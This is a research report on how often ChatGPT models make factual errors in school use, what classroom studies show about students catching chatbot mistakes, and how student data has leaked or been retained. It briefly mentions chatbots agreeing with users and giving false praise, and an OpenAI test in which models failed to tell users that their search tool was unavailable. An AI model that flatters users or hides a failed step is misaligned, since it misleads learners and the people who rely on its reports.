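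In 2026 OpenAI has mostly reported how much each model improves on the last. It now sells models in different sizes, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of that family and Luna as the fastest and cheapest to run. For the August update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: ordinary chats that depend heavily on facts, chats in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives more exact figures for the last set. The figure for GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier default model, comes from Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*.

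| Newer model, compared with older | Questions | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | 52.5% fewer false claims |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | 62% fewer answers with an error |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy chats; flagged chats | Roughly 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | 68% fewer answers with an error |
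| GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy chats; flagged chats | Roughly 60% |

Multiplying these falls together would be misleading, because the first row counts claims and the second counts answers. The flagged chats also favour newer models somewhat. An older model had already got those questions wrong, sometimes only through chance in its choice of words, while a new model gets a fresh try. OpenAI warns that none of the three sets measures how often users encounter errors.

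GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the most accurate model for which OpenAI has given an absolute hallucination rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared saved copies of the launch announcement. The first copy listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About three hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening they were back to 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

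Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. That number matters when the rate is as low as Astra's 4.2%. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points. With 100, it would be about 4 points, so the true rate could be close to zero or nearly 8%. Astra is still well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol unless the test was very small. The smaller GPT-6 models also seem to have improved. *GPT-6 Sol vient de sortir* (Rakt, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many errors, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says both models were trained by methods similar to Astra's.

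### School subjects

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026 and kept that place until August. Neowin reports its scores on three standard exams, which give the error rates here:

| Exam | What it contains | Questions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Contest mathematics for strong high school students | 15 per paper, two papers a year | 18.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, multiple choice | 198 in the version that developers usually report | 14.4% |
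| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with diagrams, charts and other images | 1,730 | 24% |

A model that solves four out of five contest problems in mathematics should very rarely fail to add two fractions, though the score doesn't show how rarely. The best models have since gone far beyond school level. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. When a current model gives a student a wrong answer in algebra, the cause is more likely to be a blurred photo or a condition left out of the question than the difficulty of the algebra. The chatbot may also use a method the class hasn't learned, which an answer key wouldn't count as an error.

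Questions with images produced the most errors of the three. They covered harder material than schools teach, but school questions with images also require the model to read the picture before it can reason about it. If it misreads the scale on a graph or the direction of an arrow in a circuit, its answer can be wrong even when the rest of its reasoning is correct. Schools therefore have reason to treat a request to explain a diagram as riskier than the same question in words.

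History and literature rely more on facts and quotations than on long reasoning, so the fact-heavy chats in OpenAI's August test are the nearest equivalent. GPT-5.6 Luna improved least on these chats, by roughly 30%, while its errors on medical, legal and financial questions fell by more than 60%. Students using the free version in August therefore saw a smaller improvement on ordinary facts than the headline figure of 62%. Neither that test nor the one with flagged chats for GPT-6 Astra breaks down results by school subject, age group or language.

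The theorem of Kalai and colleagues implies that errors in the humanities should be concentrated in rarely mentioned facts, such as the name of a local strike leader in 1911. A web search can supply such facts if they are online and the chatbot finds the right page.

Whether ChatGPT invents references depends heavily on whether its web search works. In one test, OpenAI gave its models a task that would normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable, then checked whether the final message mentioned the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the standing instructions it normally gives ChatGPT to prevent such behaviour, so failures in real use should be less common. Still, a school that blocks web search may recreate the conditions in which older chatbots made up sources.

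Local curriculum content is the hardest to test with a published exam, because the right answer may depend on one district's scheme of work. A teacher can run a small test of 30 questions instead, but if a chatbot answers them all correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05). To be equally confident that the rate is below 2%, the teacher would need 149 correct answers in a row. But one wrong answer in the first ten is a good reason to check that topic carefully.

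There is reason to expect more errors in languages other than English. A model is trained on far less text in Welsh or Somali, for example, so more of the facts and school terms in those languages appear only rarely in its training data. Much of what it learns in English carries over to other languages, so the gap needn't be large for science or mathematics, but it is likely to be larger for national literature and local history. OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that transcripts of uploaded audio may contain errors and that performance may vary across languages, so a teacher who uses ChatGPT to transcribe a French oral exam should keep the recording.

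### Whether students get the model that OpenAI tested

Most students don't use the model with the best scores. According to OpenAI, ordinary chats moved in October 2026 to GPT-6 Luna on the Free and low-cost Go plans, and to GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the 4.2% figure, answers ordinary chats only at the "Pro" reasoning setting. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversations in late November.

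From August, OpenAI used the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two different models. The July version ran in Codex (OpenAI's programming tool) and in the part of ChatGPT for longer work tasks, while a new August version ran in ordinary chats. The July card therefore doesn't describe the Sol that a Plus subscriber was chatting with that autumn, even though the names match.

The gap between the free and paid versions of ChatGPT is disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* complained in August that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the previous free default and that it was inaccurate to describe free users as restricted to a weaker experience. Both points can be true, but in a class where only some families pay for ChatGPT, the difference between students matters as well as the improvement since last year.

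The model behind a school-managed account is harder to identify. The October release note lists six plans but not ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT for Teachers. According to other notes, which cover Edu's models in Codex and in longer work tasks, workspace owners can control access to some of them. Two universities with the same contract may therefore offer their students different models, and the quickest way to find out which one a school has is to ask its administrator.

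The reasoning setting matters too. Forlini notes that, according to OpenAI, the scores in its launch announcements are the highest a model reached at any level of effort. A student on the free plan gets a quick answer by default and has to press a "Think" button for a slower one. OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged chats was especially large at the quickest settings, which is encouraging for hurried users, but it did not test Luna.

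OpenAI's published tests for teenagers check whether the model follows the rules for under-18s in six areas, including self-harm, sexual content and eating disorders. None of the tests measures how accurately it answers schoolwork questions.

A vendor's instructions and software can also greatly affect how often a classroom AI tool is wrong. The Arc Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a more powerful set of tools, Forlini reports. Puzzles aren't schoolwork, but a school learns little about a tutor's error rate from a vendor's claim that it "runs on GPT-6."

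### Marking and feedback

A chatbot that answers questions well may still mark badly. It has to apply one teacher's standard to thirty pieces of writing, including wrong answers that make partial sense. Researchers usually test this by comparing its marks with a human's, but the simplest measure, the share of identical marks, can be misleading.

In a hypothetical class of 30, a teacher passes 27 essays and fails three. ChatGPT also fails three, but only one of them is an essay the teacher failed. The two agree on 26 of the 30 essays, or 87%, yet ChatGPT misses two of the three students who needed help and fails two who had done well enough.

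Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Two markers who each pass 90% of essays at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is the actual gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain. With actual agreement of 86.7%, it is (0.867 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. For marks on a longer scale, researchers often use a weighted version that counts a gap of two grades four times as heavily as a gap of one. Any such figure should be compared with the agreement between two teachers marking the same essays, because teachers don't fully agree either.

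Riahi and colleagues used an AI scorer that matched their own scores 83% of the time. This gives a rough idea of what a good AI marker can do, although it was scoring teachers' chatbots and not students' essays. At that rate, about five students in a class of 30 would get a different mark from the one their teacher would give. That is tolerable for comments on a draft but hard to defend for a final grade. Schools would probably see less agreement, since the researchers tuned the prompts against their own scores and most teachers won't.

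Inconsistent marking is a separate problem. If a student submits the same essay twice and gets a B and then a C, at least one mark is wrong. Before relying on any marks, a teacher can test for this by submitting five essays three times each, in separate chats. A chatbot can also be consistently too generous, which repeated runs won't reveal. The teacher can check for that by comparing the chatbot's marks with their own on a few essays they have already marked.

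Marking essays against a list of points probably biases scores toward longer answers. OpenAI had to correct its health scores because longer answers earned more points from the marking list. A student who writes more may likewise score higher without understanding more, whether a person or an AI does the marking.

ChatGPT can mark a student's work correctly and still give bad feedback. It may point to the wrong line in a faulty solution, or "correct" a sentence that was fine. Marks won't show either error, so a test of feedback needs an expert to read the explanations. Chatbots also tend to agree with the user, so they may give false praise. OpenAI says the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but its announcement gives no figure for how often the model does so.

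Since September 2026, ChatGPT has been able to turn a student's notes into flashcards and save them for later practice, so the student sees any mistake on a card again every time they revise with it.

### What an error rate means for a class of 30

Suppose 30 students each ask ChatGPT ten questions in a lesson, 300 in all. At an error rate of 2%, about 6 of the 300 answers will be wrong. The chance that all ten of one student's answers are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.82, so each student has an 18% chance of meeting at least one wrong answer. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, including those from OpenAI's 2025 chart:

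| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers out of 300 | Chance that a student meets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 18% |
| 4.8% (gpt-5-thinking) | 14 | 39% |
| 10% | 30 | 65% |
| 11.6% (gpt-5-main) | 35 | 71% |
| 20.6% (GPT-4o) | 62 | 90% |

The chart's three rates cover chats on every kind of subject and count only major errors, so they are a rough guide to how often ChatGPT will be wrong in a lesson. The rate is probably closer to 2% than 10% for routine questions to a current model, but 10% is plausible for obscure facts, local history or photographed diagrams. Even at 2%, the chance that nobody in the class gets a wrong answer is only about 0.2%, so a teacher who plans such a lesson should expect errors, which students may not notice.

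The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer doesn't make another more or less likely. That is often false in a classroom. If all 30 students type the same ten questions from a worksheet, and the model consistently gets certain questions wrong, they will all get the same wrong answers. Each student's chance of getting an error is still 18%, and the average is still 6 wrong answers per lesson. But about 82% of lessons have no errors, and in the rest the whole class gets the same errors, with about 33 wrong answers on average.

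Errors also cluster within a conversation, because the model builds on what it has already written. If ChatGPT gets the first step of a physics problem wrong, its answers to the next two questions about that problem will probably be wrong too. If errors come in groups of three, the six wrong answers go to about two students instead of five or six, but each of those students gets a consistent and therefore more convincing wrong account.

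A teacher who tries the worksheet in ChatGPT the evening before class, preferably on the same kind of account the students use, will catch most of the errors that the whole class would see. This does little to catch errors that only individual students see, which come from questions they think up themselves.

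## What happens when students use a fallible chatbot: classroom studies

Students miss many of a chatbot's mistakes, even when researchers pay them to report any they find. Believing a wrong answer lowers their marks on that task, but there is less evidence that it harms their later work without the chatbot. In the largest school experiment, more of the harm seems to have come from students copying answers, right or wrong, than from the chatbot's errors. Many of these experiments used university students, older models or chatbots other than ChatGPT.

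### How many planted errors students catch

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson topic. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, used the chatbot while working through practice problems. They could also consult an online textbook and a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for using a button under each reply to report problems with it.

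Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The researchers targeted the errors at what participants were trying to learn, so random errors would probably do less harm. Some participants may also have noticed errors without reporting them.

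Students do better when finding errors is the whole task. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-written report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors. These were four false citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that the evidence didn't support. An error counted as caught only if the student explained what was wrong. On average, students caught 54% of the errors. A student asking ChatGPT about the causes of a war is much more like Li's participants, because nobody has told them that the answer contains mistakes.

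A chatbot can also miss students' mistakes. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) is a study of children who showed Google's Gemini their work in Scratch, a beginners' programming language made of coloured blocks. The researchers categorised 1,170 of its replies in classrooms. In 555 of them the child had made a mistake, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two-thirds. In the pilot it had missed only 8 of 45, so a school that relied on the pilot would have badly underestimated the problem.

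*Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) surveyed 52 physics students before a lesson on language models, and 54% agreed that such models can accurately check their work for mistakes.

### Weak and strong prior knowledge

Students usually check an answer by comparing it with what they already know. All 21 upper secondary students interviewed for *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* described doing this. One student, who had memorised the whole process of photosynthesis from the textbook, noticed that a chatbot had swapped its two stages. The method is quick, but it can't help much with a topic the student hasn't learned yet.

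Li and colleagues found that some participants felt no need to check the chatbot's answers unless one contradicted what they already knew, and beginners often knew too little to notice a contradiction. Women and participants with less prior knowledge lost more marks when they encountered errors. Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors, while those who trusted the chatbot less reported them more often.

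Some errors are also more likely than others to mislead students. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations. Students will soon notice if an answer of €0.30 is marked wrong because the solution says 30 cents, but they may believe a misleading explanation of a statistical concept. According to *VArsity* (2025), which tested chatbots on power engineering, the logical errors of recent models often resemble students' own. A student with the same misconception will probably find such an answer especially persuasive.

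Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, found a smaller role for prior knowledge. They gave 252 learners feedback on twelve maths problems and randomly varied how much of it was wrong. Learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how the feedback affected learning. However, the tests came straight after the lesson and repeated the same questions.

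### ChatGPT-5 in three Greek high schools

The study closest to ordinary use of a recent ChatGPT in school comes from Greece. Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, worked with 109 students aged 16 at three high schools in September and October 2025. Only 34 had used generative AI before, in every case ChatGPT. Over three days and about eight hours, as part of a compulsory course called Technology, the students used ChatGPT-5 to:

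- look up a topic of their choice and ask follow-up questions
- write a CV for an imaginary summer job
- summarise a document and a video
- generate an image
- make a five-question quiz on a subject they found hard
- explain a difficult concept as if to a child of seven, then ten, then fourteen.

They also had a lesson on hallucinations, in which Sivenas showed them factual questions that ChatGPT-5 was known to get wrong. The students asked it the same questions, looked up the right answers, and then searched for errors on topics of their own.

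Afterwards 36 students volunteered for interviews of eight to ten minutes. Of these, 21 were unsure whether ChatGPT's content was accurate. Nine students said they needed to verify its answers, which could take a long time. Eleven felt anxious about its feedback, and said it kept suggesting revisions until they felt their work would never be good enough. Four were concerned about privacy. They didn't know where their information was stored or who could see it, and some were reluctant to give personal details for the account or the CV.

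Many students said they would in future mainly ask about subjects they already knew something about, so that they could judge the answers. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding". It protects students from some errors, but it rules out one of the main reasons to use a chatbot, which is to learn something new. Even after a lesson designed to make them question ChatGPT's output, seven of the 36 students expected to learn new things from it without questioning what it told them.

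All 21 students who doubted ChatGPT's accuracy had read the notice under the message box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Twenty of them thought the notice referred to mathematical calculations and didn't know that it covered invented facts.

The 36 interviews show what students of this age can worry about and how they misread a warning, but they are poor evidence of how common each worry is. Even if the 36 were a random sample, a worry mentioned by 21 of them could be shared by anywhere from about 41% to 74% of students, and one mentioned by 4 could be shared by about 3% to 26%. The students were volunteers, and Sivenas had just spent part of a lesson showing them errors, which probably increased the first figure. He had no comparison group and didn't test whether students caught more errors afterwards or learned less because of errors. What they said about future use was only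 an intention.

### The Turkish field experiment

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured learning on a much larger scale, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, grades 9 to 11, at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Each of four 90-minute sessions began with a teacher reviewing a maths topic. The students then solved practice problems and finally sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both parts counted towards students' grades.

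The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4, much like the ChatGPT of the time. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions to give hints and not full solutions. For each problem, teachers had also supplied it with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. The table gives the average marks that the researchers' estimates imply:

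| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Plain GPT-4 lowered exam scores from 32% to 27%, a drop of about five marks in a hundred that is often quoted as 17%. GPT Tutor removed this loss, but its users scored no higher than students who had only a textbook, even though they believed they had.

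GPT Base could have harmed students by giving wrong answers or by letting them skip the work. To separate these two effects, the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right 51% of the time, made a logical error 42% and an arithmetic error 8%. The researchers then estimated how students' marks on each problem varied with the chatbot's error rate on that problem.

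Errors clearly hurt during practice. On a problem that GPT Base always solved correctly, students who had it scored about 36 points out of 100 higher than students with a textbook. On a problem where it always reasoned wrongly, they scored about 9 points lower. In the exam, the pattern nearly vanished. The estimated effect of having had GPT Base was:

−3.5 points − 2.9 × (rate of logical errors) − 9.9 × (rate of arithmetic errors)

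With the average rates of 0.42 and 0.08, this comes to −3.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −5.5 points, which matches the overall loss. So about two-thirds of the loss would remain on problems that the chatbot always got right, and about a third is associated with its errors. This split is only a best guess, because none of the three figures is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level. The figure for logical errors is so uncertain that they could account for most of the loss or none of it.

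Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", and the chat records support this, since its users most often just asked for the answer. GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered practice marks about as much as its logical errors did, although a high school student who read the working should catch arithmetic errors more easily. Students who copy an answer without reading the explanation may not absorb its false reasoning, but they don't learn the method either.

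This may also explain why Li and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their marks come from practice problems that participants solved with the chatbot available, and errors also hurt performance at that stage in Turkey.

The GPT Tutor results don't show which safeguard mattered, because the tutor was both given teachers' solutions, which made it more accurate, and instructed not to give answers away. A current model would get far fewer of these problems wrong than GPT-4 did, so errors should now do less harm, but better accuracy doesn't stop students from copying.

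### Trials with newer chatbots

Later experiments with more capable models mostly find that learning depends on how students use the chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. Students who had AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who let it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so those who used it as a tutor may already have been keener to learn.

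Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, ran a randomised trial with 318 university students learning either Python, a programming language, or game theory. Two-thirds of them could use a GPT assistant while studying, and everyone took the exam without it. The researchers sorted the 158 game-theory students who had the assistant by what they mostly did with it during an assignment:

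| Main behaviour | Students |
|---|---|
| Copied its answers | 47 |
| Tried the problem first, then asked | 47 |
| Did not use it | 33 |
| Found and corrected its errors | 24 |
| Checked or questioned its answers | 7 |

Students who copied did little better in the exam than those who had no assistant. Students who tried first, checked or corrected did better. They were more likely to have strong prior knowledge, so some of their advantage would have existed anyway. But after the researchers accounted for behaviour, the link between prior knowledge and exam scores shrank by 19% in game theory and 32% in Python. Nobody in the Python course fell into the error-correcting group, because GPT-4o got nearly all of the Python problems right.

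The British maths platform Eedi and Google tested an AI tutor with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), students who had help from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students with human tutors alone. The tutors praised LearnLM's draft questions for encouraging students to think. The gap is modest for a trial of this size, and Google was testing its own product, but the result shows that a fallible model need not harm learning when teachers or tutors help to run it.

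Evidence from schools is more mixed than that trial alone suggests. Sivenas reviews a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) of 153 high school students in Taiwan who were learning C++ programming. The group that used ChatGPT for three weeks did worse. The researchers blamed unclear explanations, hallucinations and over-reliance, but did not measure each cause separately. Sivenas also describes a 2023 study in the United Arab Emirates in which students who used ChatGPT for four weeks did substantially better in physics.

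*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between ChatGPT versions, although GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on tests of reasoning. This may mean that errors are not the main thing holding students back, or the tasks may have been easy enough for the older model.

Teachers may rely on chatbots too. The American think tank FutureEd describes a newer Turkish experiment that followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in spring 2025. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, thinks that teachers may be using AI to replace their lesson plans and homework instead of improving them, and that this lowers the quality. Allowing only teachers to use ChatGPT would not prevent this.

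### Teaching students to check

Many schools now hope to protect students by showing them what chatbots get wrong, and New York requires high schools to teach about AI. ABC News' *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026) describes a training day for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. It labelled Egypt "Sopth" and Mali "Mail". Bickerstaff recommends the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep students from trusting AI too much. The district's course for students teaches them to always verify facts, and one teacher plans to discuss hallucinations in his research class.

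These are impressions, and nobody in the story compared students who had the lessons with students who hadn't. The map may not be good practice for finding errors, because "Sopth" is obviously wrong, whereas the errors that Li and colleagues' participants missed were fluent statements about statistics. The Greek lesson was more realistic because students had to look up the right answers, but Sivenas did not measure whether they got better at finding errors.

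Warning students that ChatGPT can be wrong seems to do little by itself. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings made no meaningful difference to medical students' diagnoses. Those students already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, so a warning might have more effect on younger students who trust it.

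Telling students to evaluate the answers does not ensure that they will. Fan and Chang randomly gave students one of four ways to write reports over four rounds, then took the AI away and tested who could find the 12 planted errors:

| What the AI did in each round | Errors caught, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Wrote a draft, which the student judged and revised | 7.3 |
| Gave feedback on the student's draft | 6.3 |
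| Revised the student's draft, and the student accepted or rejected each change | 6.1 |
| Nothing | 6.1 |

Practice at judging whole AI drafts helped students catch about one more error out of 12 and improved the reports they wrote without AI. But some students avoided the practice by asking the AI to do the judging for them. On average, this was 28% of the group's requests to the AI, and students who habitually delegated work did it most. Students who had the AI comment on their own drafts, which many teachers would regard as the safest use, became no better at writing or finding errors than students who used no AI.

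Changing the chatbot's answers can also help. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners caught more logical errors when answers were shorter, though they didn't consult other resources more often. When the chatbot always sounded uncertain, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, perhaps because constant hedging doesn't help learners tell which answers to check.

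Sources are the most obvious aid, now that ChatGPT can search the web. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations could make people rely on the chatbot more. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Explanations did better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school entrance test. People recovered from 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answer, and from 47.5%, still less than half, when they also saw its explanation.

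Telling people the right answer produced the largest measured change. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently wrong chatbot 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time and the right one 38%. A teacher can get some of the same benefit by handing out an answer key after a chatbot exercise, though that doesn't cover questions students think up at home.

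### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

A more accurate chatbot might be more dangerous in one respect, because people stop checking it. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Checking also finds fewer errors for the same effort as accuracy improves. If checking an answer takes two minutes and one answer in five is wrong, a student finds an error for every ten minutes of checking. If one in fifty is wrong, it takes 100 minutes, and most students will sensibly give up. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) points to a similar imbalance in writing tools, where accepting a whole batch of suggestions takes one click but judging each one takes effort.

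The trial by Steinbach and colleagues gives some support to this idea. Learners improved significantly when all the feedback was right and, surprisingly, when all of it was wrong, but not when half was wrong. The researchers think that learners in the all-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about the maths. Mixed feedback may have been right often enough for learners to trust it, but wrong too often for them to learn from it.

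Jones and colleagues found that a good record can make later bad advice more convincing. After four conversations in which the chatbot was right, some participants had one in which it argued for a falsehood, and it still persuaded them far more often than chance. But reliance was high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors, so people don't need a long run of good answers before they trust a chatbot. Even a chatbot that was wrong every time remained persuasive when nobody told participants the truth.

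None of these experiments compared a 20% error rate with a 2% one, roughly the improvement that schools have seen. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that students now catch a smaller share of ChatGPT's errors than they did in 2024.

Even so, students should miss fewer errors in total. With GPT-4o, a 300-answer lesson would contain 62 wrong answers, and students who caught 15% of them would miss about 53. At an error rate of 2%, there would be only about six to miss. Each of those may do more damage, because the student has less reason to doubt it and is more likely to be asking about something obscure, where neither classmates nor the textbook would correct the error.

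## What happens to student data: incidents, contracts and audits

ChatGPT user data has leaked several times since 2023, but none of the documented incidents exposed as many student records as recent breaches at school software companies. A school's risk depends more on which accounts people use and what they type into them than on such leaks. In 2025, court orders covered the conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users but not those of ChatGPT Edu customers. A district can hold OpenAI to a privacy contract only if it has signed one.

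### Faults at OpenAI and its suppliers

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to the temporary store where its servers kept user information so that they could fetch it quickly:

1. The servers shared a set of connections to the store. Each connection worked like a queue, with requests going in and answers coming out in order.
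2. Sometimes a server cancelled a request after sending it. The answer still arrived, but nothing was waiting for it.
3. The next request on that connection then picked up the leftover answer, much as a customer might get the coffee of someone who had walked out.

The leftover data was usually the wrong type for the request, so the user saw only an error message. Sometimes the type matched, and the user saw another person's information. A server change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day had caused a jump in cancelled requests.

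Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, email and postal addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's details actually reached anyone else. It took ChatGPT offline, fixed the fault, added a check that stored data belongs to the person requesting it, and notified the affected subscribers. The incident had no particular connection to schools, though a chat title such as "Behaviour plan for Jayden" would by itself disclose information about a student.

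The November 2025 incident began at Mixpanel, a company that measured traffic on OpenAI's website for software developers. On 9 November, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had copied some of its data. It gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no chats, passwords or payment details.

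OpenAI first described the victims as users of its developer service. In December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the developer site, but it gave no total. OpenAI has stopped using Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for suppliers. The stolen details are most useful for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords. A school IT administrator who had once asked OpenAI for help would be an attractive target.

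### Chats that users made public

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by sending someone a link. For a while in 2025, they could also choose to let search engines find the shared chat. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations on Google. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025. According to Search Engine Land, the company conceded that people could too easily share more than they intended, and it began working to get the chats out of search results. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) also reports the removal.

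The 4,500 figure comes from one search, so the real number was probably higher. Nobody has shown how many of the chats came from students or teachers. The users had chosen the setting themselves, perhaps without understanding it, so no security system failed. A contract alone can't rule out that kind of mistake, but a district can ask for an account in which an administrator controls sharing.

### Stolen accounts

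Someone who takes over a teacher's email can often reset the password of a ChatGPT account registered to that address and read its saved conversations. The best evidence on this route is about school email, not ChatGPT. Merod (2026), in *Cybersecurity incidents hit over 50% of schools and districts in past year*, reports that 87% of school leaders mentioned phishing or email compromise, though that figure may cover only the schools that had an incident.

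These figures don't show how many ChatGPT accounts thieves have opened, or whether they found student records there. OpenAI recommends multi-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity besides the password. It advises organisations to require this at the single sign-on that staff use for all their software. Deleting old chats also helps, since a thief who gets into the account can't read them.

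### Records that staff paste in

Pasting a student's record into ChatGPT gives the record to OpenAI, even if no one outside the company ever sees it. The practice may be common. According to OpenAI, educators sent about 900,000 messages about report cards and progress reports between 1 January and 16 July 2026, or roughly 4,600 a day. They also sent more than 100,000 about teacher-evaluation materials, which can hold sensitive information about colleagues. OpenAI hasn't published how many of these messages named anyone, and some probably asked only for a kinder way to phrase a comment.

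A company can also give teachers the wrong impression about what they may upload. In July 2026, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers and pledged to align its handling of student data with FERPA. In August, Anthropic clarified that teachers who upload student work without further district approval might still violate FERPA, according to Sparks (2026) in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*. Teachers who had read only the July pledge could easily have uploaded student essays in good faith.

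### Chats kept or handed over for a lawsuit

When someone deletes a chat from a personal account, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. In spring 2025, a court ordered the company to keep deleted chats because The New York Times, which was suing it over copyright, wanted to preserve possible evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most developers who used its models. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt.

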